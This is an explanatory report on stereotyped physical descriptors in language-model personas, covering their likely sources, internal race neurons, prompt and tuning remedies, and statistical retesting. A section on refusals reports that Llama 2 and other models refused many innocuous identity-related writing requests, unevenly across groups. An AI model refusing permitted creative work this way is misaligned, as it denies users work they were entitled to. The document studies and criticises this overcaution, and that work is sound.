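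Skin tone clearly affects how these models represent an emoji. But the direction of the bias depends on the test, so the results can't predict whether a model will favour lighter or darker skin in a decision, let alone how it will describe a person.

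## Reducing the pattern and checking the result

Stereotyped descriptions in a model's output could come from the web text it first learns from, the tuning that later shapes its answers, training text written by other models, or the prompt. The evidence is strongest for the prompt, because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. When Lutz and colleagues changed only the prompt, using surnames and an interview format lowered the number of marked words in all five models. The other three causes are harder to separate, since developers rarely publish their training data or tuning methods.

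### Where the descriptors may come from

American writers mention race mainly when a person isn't White, so web text probably contains far more passages that introduce an "Asian woman" and describe her looks than passages that do this for a "White woman". A prompt that specifies a race resembles those passages, which plausibly leads the model to describe looks too, but no published study seems to have traced "petite" or "almond-shaped" to particular training texts. Cheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the praise in GPT-4's personas came from training text, from OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias or from something else.

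Tuning may explain why the stereotypes are compliments. Developers tune a model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting it to produce more of what the raters preferred. Cheng and colleagues point out that the criterion closest to stereotyping in the rating rubric OpenAI released in 2022 was "Denigrates a protected class". A rater applying it would penalize "lazy" but not "delicate". But the rubric was for different models from the ones they tested, so they drew no firm conclusion.

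Later results fit the idea. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gave models fill-in-the-blank prompts that paired an identity with negative descriptors, such as "criminal", or positive ones, such as "refined". For race, the models refused 13.6% of the negative prompts and 3.4% of the positive ones. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models' simulated survey answers with real people's and found that the models tended to give kinder answers to value-laden questions. It traced this tendency to tuning, which had a stronger effect in larger models. Neither study examined descriptions of people.

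Tuning also seems to address stereotypes about race better than stereotypes about looks. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotyped answer, though the correct answer was always "unknown". On a scale where 0 means no net bias and 100 means a stereotyped answer every time, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 for race and 70 for physical appearance.

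Published work shows a descriptor entering a model's training data by only one route, synthetic text. In *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) needed captions to train a model to describe faces. They gave GPT-4o 10,954 photographs, each with the person's age, gender and ethnicity, and had it answer eight requests about each one, which produced 87,632 question-and-answer pairs. For a boy labelled East Asian, one answer lists "almond-shaped eyes with a structure typical to the ethnic identification provided".

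The researchers then removed the label from the question but kept the answer, so the new model learned to produce the phrase from the face alone, although GPT-4o had written it after reading "East Asian". They published this caption as a sample, so it doesn't show how common the phrase is in the set or whether training on the set made the new model use it more. The captions are public, so anyone could count how often the phrase appears for each group.

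### Race cues inside a model

Some researchers have tried to change how a model handles race internally. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise race from the numbers inside each model. They then looked for individual units, called neurons, whose output pointed in the direction the classifier had learned, and worked out which words each neuron made more likely. One neuron in Llama made Chinese surnames more likely. In all three models, some neurons linked to Native Americans made words such as "colonial" more likely, and some linked to Black people did the same for words about slavery or offensive racial terms.

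Hu and colleagues then gave the models sentences from clinical notes that only hinted at a patient's race, for example by mentioning a language or a country, and asked which race the patient was. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers reversed the output of the neurons linked to explicit racial terms and asked again about the patients the models had misclassified.

| Model | Most common error | Number of errors | Corrected by the mildest reversal |
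|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient classified as Asian | 27 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient classified as Black | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient classified as Asian | 395 | about 80% |

Reversing the neurons linked to countries and languages worked less well and left some of the original errors in place. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated for the change. Stronger reversals made the answers worse. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers became "Unknown", and Mistral's drifted towards "Asian" instead of the correct "White". The intervention changed how the models used information about race, but did not erase that information, which was spread across many neurons.

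The task was to name a race, which is very different from describing someone's appearance. The published word lists for these neurons are mostly places, surnames and group labels, with almost nothing about appearance except colour words such as "dark". There is no evidence yet that reversing these neurons would stop a model from writing "petite", but researchers could test this while the model generates personas.

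Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that making a model more aware of race could reduce bias. When they asked Llama 3 70B directly whether "black" went with negative words, guilt or weapons, it agreed 49.6% of the time before tuning and 8.1% after. When they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave "black" the negative word 64.1% of the time before tuning and 91.4% after. In a smaller version of the model, tuning had made it treat "black" as a colour where the word might have meant a race. Inserting the model's internal signal for race lowered the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

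Part of that bias may reflect colour rather than race, since revolvers are often black. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, which can only refer to people, the tuned model made the biased pairing 38.5% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. Even so, the experiment points to a risk in trying to remove stereotypes by making a model ignore race.

### Asking for equal detail, or for none

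No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured descriptors by group before and after a remedy, except the prompt comparison by Lutz and colleagues, which counted marked words of every kind. Support for each remedy therefore comes from studies of other tasks and from reasoning about what could go wrong.

One remedy is to ask for the same physical detail about everyone, such as one plain phrase each for skin, hair and build. This is easy to check, and it addresses the problem of a model that dwells on a Black woman's hair and skips a White woman's. But the descriptions can still differ in content. The character sheets that Siddique and two colleagues collected all had the same fields, yet the entries differed by group. A model can still enter a word like "petite" under build. An instruction that also bans comparisons and praise might do better, but it would still add details such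 as eye colour to texts that don't need them.

Asking the model to leave out physical descriptions avoids that problem and makes sense for many tasks. A bank that wants a profile of a typical customer, for example, doesn't need to know what she looks like. Words about heritage and resilience will still appear, because they don't describe looks.

The drawback is greater in fiction, because when nothing indicates a character's race, the character tends to default to White, as the writers who tried *Fabula* found. McKenna and Tshuma gave ChatGPT a name with no clear racial signal, and it placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. The four chatbots they tested treated that name much more like the White South African names than the Black ones. For *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) generated stories in English and Swedish with two older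 models, and by far the most common names in both languages were Sarah and John.

Leaving out race isn't always a fault. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define erasure as giving something less emphasis than a specified alternative would, where the alternative does less to repeat an unjust pattern. What the text is supposed to reflect also matters. If an article never mentions anyone's nationality, a summary that leaves it out doesn't erase it. But if a novelist asks for 20 residents of a diverse city and every one reads as White, a more diverse cast is the obvious alternative, and the model's version repeats a long history of leaving other people out. Liu and colleagues also cite research on banned-word lists, which can block discussion of race along with abuse.

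### Telling the model not to stereotype

The main advantages of adding "avoid stereotypes" to a prompt are that it takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals.

Cao and colleagues tested such an instruction on their generated user profiles, which leave out appearance. The instruction asked for diversity in gender, age, ethnicity and other respects, and for neutral, inclusive descriptions without stereotypes. They compared the new profiles with those from the original prompt on 16 associations, such as ethnicity with occupation and gender with education. None weakened significantly. The comparison seems to have covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. But 14 of the 16 p-values are above 0.6. If the test looked only for a reduction in bias, as the paper's description implies, values that high suggest that the associations more often became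 stronger.

A kinder tone doesn't necessarily make descriptions fairer. Feng and colleagues told three models to adopt personalities that were high or low in traits such as agreeableness and honesty. In open-ended writing, the personalities changed how positive the text was overall but didn't consistently narrow the differences between groups. Suppose, for example, that texts about one group score 0.5 for sentiment and texts about another score 0.7. If a warmer personality raises the scores to 0.6 and 0.8, both groups are described more positively, but the gap is still 0.2.

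Instructions can also overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) told models not to discriminate when making decisions about people. This reduced racial and gender bias without removing it, and in some cases turned a bias in favour of a group into a bias against it. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that instructions against dialect stereotypes helped some models much more than others, so an instruction that works on one model has to be tested again on any other.

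### "Powerful" and "independent"

A model can also overcorrect for a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's personas, Cheng and colleagues found "independent" among the top words only for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Others had long denied that these groups had those traits. None of these words stood out in the personas of white men, presumably because people hadn't doubted their independence.

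Cheng and colleagues explain the problem using the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect remarks to be relevant. If someone introduces two new managers, a man and a woman, and calls only the woman independent, people will wonder why that needed saying. The compliment brings to mind the old assumption that women are dependent and, like that stereotype, makes her gender the most important thing about her.

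The researchers suspect that attempts to reduce bias produced these words, though they couldn't confirm it. *StereoDetect* (2025), a dataset for training stereotype detectors, shows how this could happen. To create "anti-stereotypes", it prompted a language model to turn hostile sentences about LGBTQ+ people into affirming ones. In its example, "confused and lost" becomes "resilient, confident". But "resilient" is itself a stereotype of Black women. A detector that learned to treat the word as a sign of fairness would rate the personas that worried Cheng and colleagues as fair.

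The remedy is to use words like "powerful" evenly across groups. If a model uses "powerful" in 30% of its personas of Black women, it should use the word about as often for White men, or use it only where the character's actions justify it.

### Refusing to describe a group member

Cheng and colleagues suggested that models might decline to write a persona from only a group label, on the grounds that they can't do it without relying on stereotypes. The suggestion has some merit. The label "an Asian woman" doesn't determine what a person's face looks like, and saying so is more honest than inventing a face with a golden glow.

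In practice, models have refused many innocuous requests, and have done so more often for some identities than others. Devinney and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, 51 kinds of request, most of them innocuous. It refused, fully or partly, 3.9% of those about "someone" or "a person" and 55.4% of those that named an identity. The rate was 9.8% for "a man" and 92.2% for "a white Christian". When requests specified both race and gender, Llama 2 refused White characters more often than Black ones, perhaps because specifying whiteness is unusual enough to draw attention to race.

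The researchers argue that such refusals are themselves harmful because they present some identities as risky to mention and can leave people unable to get a story about someone like themselves. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a comedian found that a model wouldn't help with a monologue about Asian women, while another participant found that it would write one from the perspective of a white man.

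Refusals can still be uneven. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on political questions varied by 17 percentage points with the race of the person it was simulating. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) interviewed several other chatbots about identity and found that they sometimes fell back on generic "fairness talk" in their answers.

When a prompt gives only a racial or ethnic label, a better reply would be to ask how old the character is, where she lives and what the description is for, then use the answers. As with a refusal, the model would acknowledge that a label alone isn't enough to describe someone, but the user would still get a character. The questions would irritate people who wanted a quick draft, and they can't work in software that generates thousands of personas with nobody there to answer.

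### Changing what tuning rewards

Developers could also have raters mark down praise that depends on group membership. Improving the tuning criteria in this way would affect every conversation, including those with users who wouldn't think to mention stereotypes.

Some evidence suggests that rating data can change how models treat racial stereotypes. Many developers train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then use its scores to tune the main model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicted it. For race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven preferred its opposite. The seven that preferred the opposite were also the highest-ranked on a standard benchmark, among the 13 with a ranking. For gender, 12 of the 16 preferred the stereotype and none preferred the opposite.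 Progress on race evidently doesn't carry over to gender, which matters for descriptors such as "curvaceous" that depend on both.

Preferring the opposite of a stereotype is also a doubtful goal, because a model tuned towards it could learn to call every Black woman powerful.

The greater difficulty is that raters usually judge one answer at a time, so they cannot see a pattern that appears only across many answers. A single persona with a petite frame is not objectionable by itself, and a rater cannot know that the model gives the same frame to nearly half of the Asian women it describes. Raters would need to compare descriptions of two groups written from the same prompt, or look at 20 personas of one group together. No published study seems to have tried tuning a model on such judgements.

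### Review by the people described

Members of a group may notice what others miss. For this reason, Devinney and colleagues assigned the English stories for close reading according to the readers' own gender identities, and the nonbinary team member read the stories most associated with nonbinary people. The *Fabula* writers also caught faults in their own projects that a count of words for skin and hair would have missed, including female characters who were always timid, quiet or "gentle".

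Finding a fault doesn't fix it, and reviewers from the same group won't always agree, just as the companion users didn't. Careful review is also slow, and it puts the work on the people these stereotypes already harm, who should at least be paid for it.

Reviewers are probably most useful before counting starts, when they can decide which phrases matter and why. Several reviewers from each group should see the same sets of personas, including sets about White people, and the tester should report where the reviewers disagreed.

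### Retesting after a change

If a model describes Asian women as "petite" less often after a remedy, the remedy may have worked, but the model may also have switched to "slight", stopped describing their looks or stopped answering. The following retest can distinguish between these outcomes.

1. **Write fresh prompts.** Whoever designed the remedy will have tried it on certain wordings, so new ones are needed to show whether it works elsewhere. A remedy developed on self-descriptions might fail on dating profiles. Some prompts should specify no group. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of age in generated stories, makes the reason clear: a test that asks only for stories about older people can't reveal that a model prefers young characters when nobody specifies an age.

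2. **Repeat the same word test.** The old and new versions should answer the same prompts, and the tester should keep the settings, default group, prior and amount of text the same. New words matter as much as missing ones, so "slight" and "small-boned" belong in the same count as "petite", and "powerful" needs a count for every group.

3. **Check the variety within each group.** A remedy can remove "petite" and still give every Asian woman the same hair. A simple measure of sameness is the chance that two randomly chosen personas share a description, which is the sum of the squared shares. If 80% have long black hair, 10% a black bob and 10% brown waves, the chance is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it falls to 0.38.

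4. **Count refusals and descriptions with no appearance at all, separately for each group.** Suppose "petite" appears in 40 of 100 replies before the change and 20 of 100 after it. If the new version refused 50 of the requests, the word is still in 40% of the descriptions it wrote.

The second step also needs a margin of error. Suppose "petite" falls from 40% to 20% of Asian women's personas and from 10% to 8% of White women's. The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 12, an improvement of 18. With *n* personas per group from each version, the standard error of that improvement is

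SE = √{[0.4(0.6) + 0.1(0.9) + 0.2(0.8) + 0.08(0.92)] / *n*}

With 200 personas, the standard error of the improvement is 5.3 points, and the 95% range is about 8 to 28 points. With 50, the range is −3 to 39, so the remedy might have had no effect.

The tester should also compare how often each group's descriptions omit appearance. If 70% of Black women's personas now omit it but only 20% of White women's do, the model has stopped exoticising Black women by no longer describing how they look. The tester should then check replies to prompts that specify no group. If nearly everyone in them is White, the remedy has made Black women less visible in both sets of replies.
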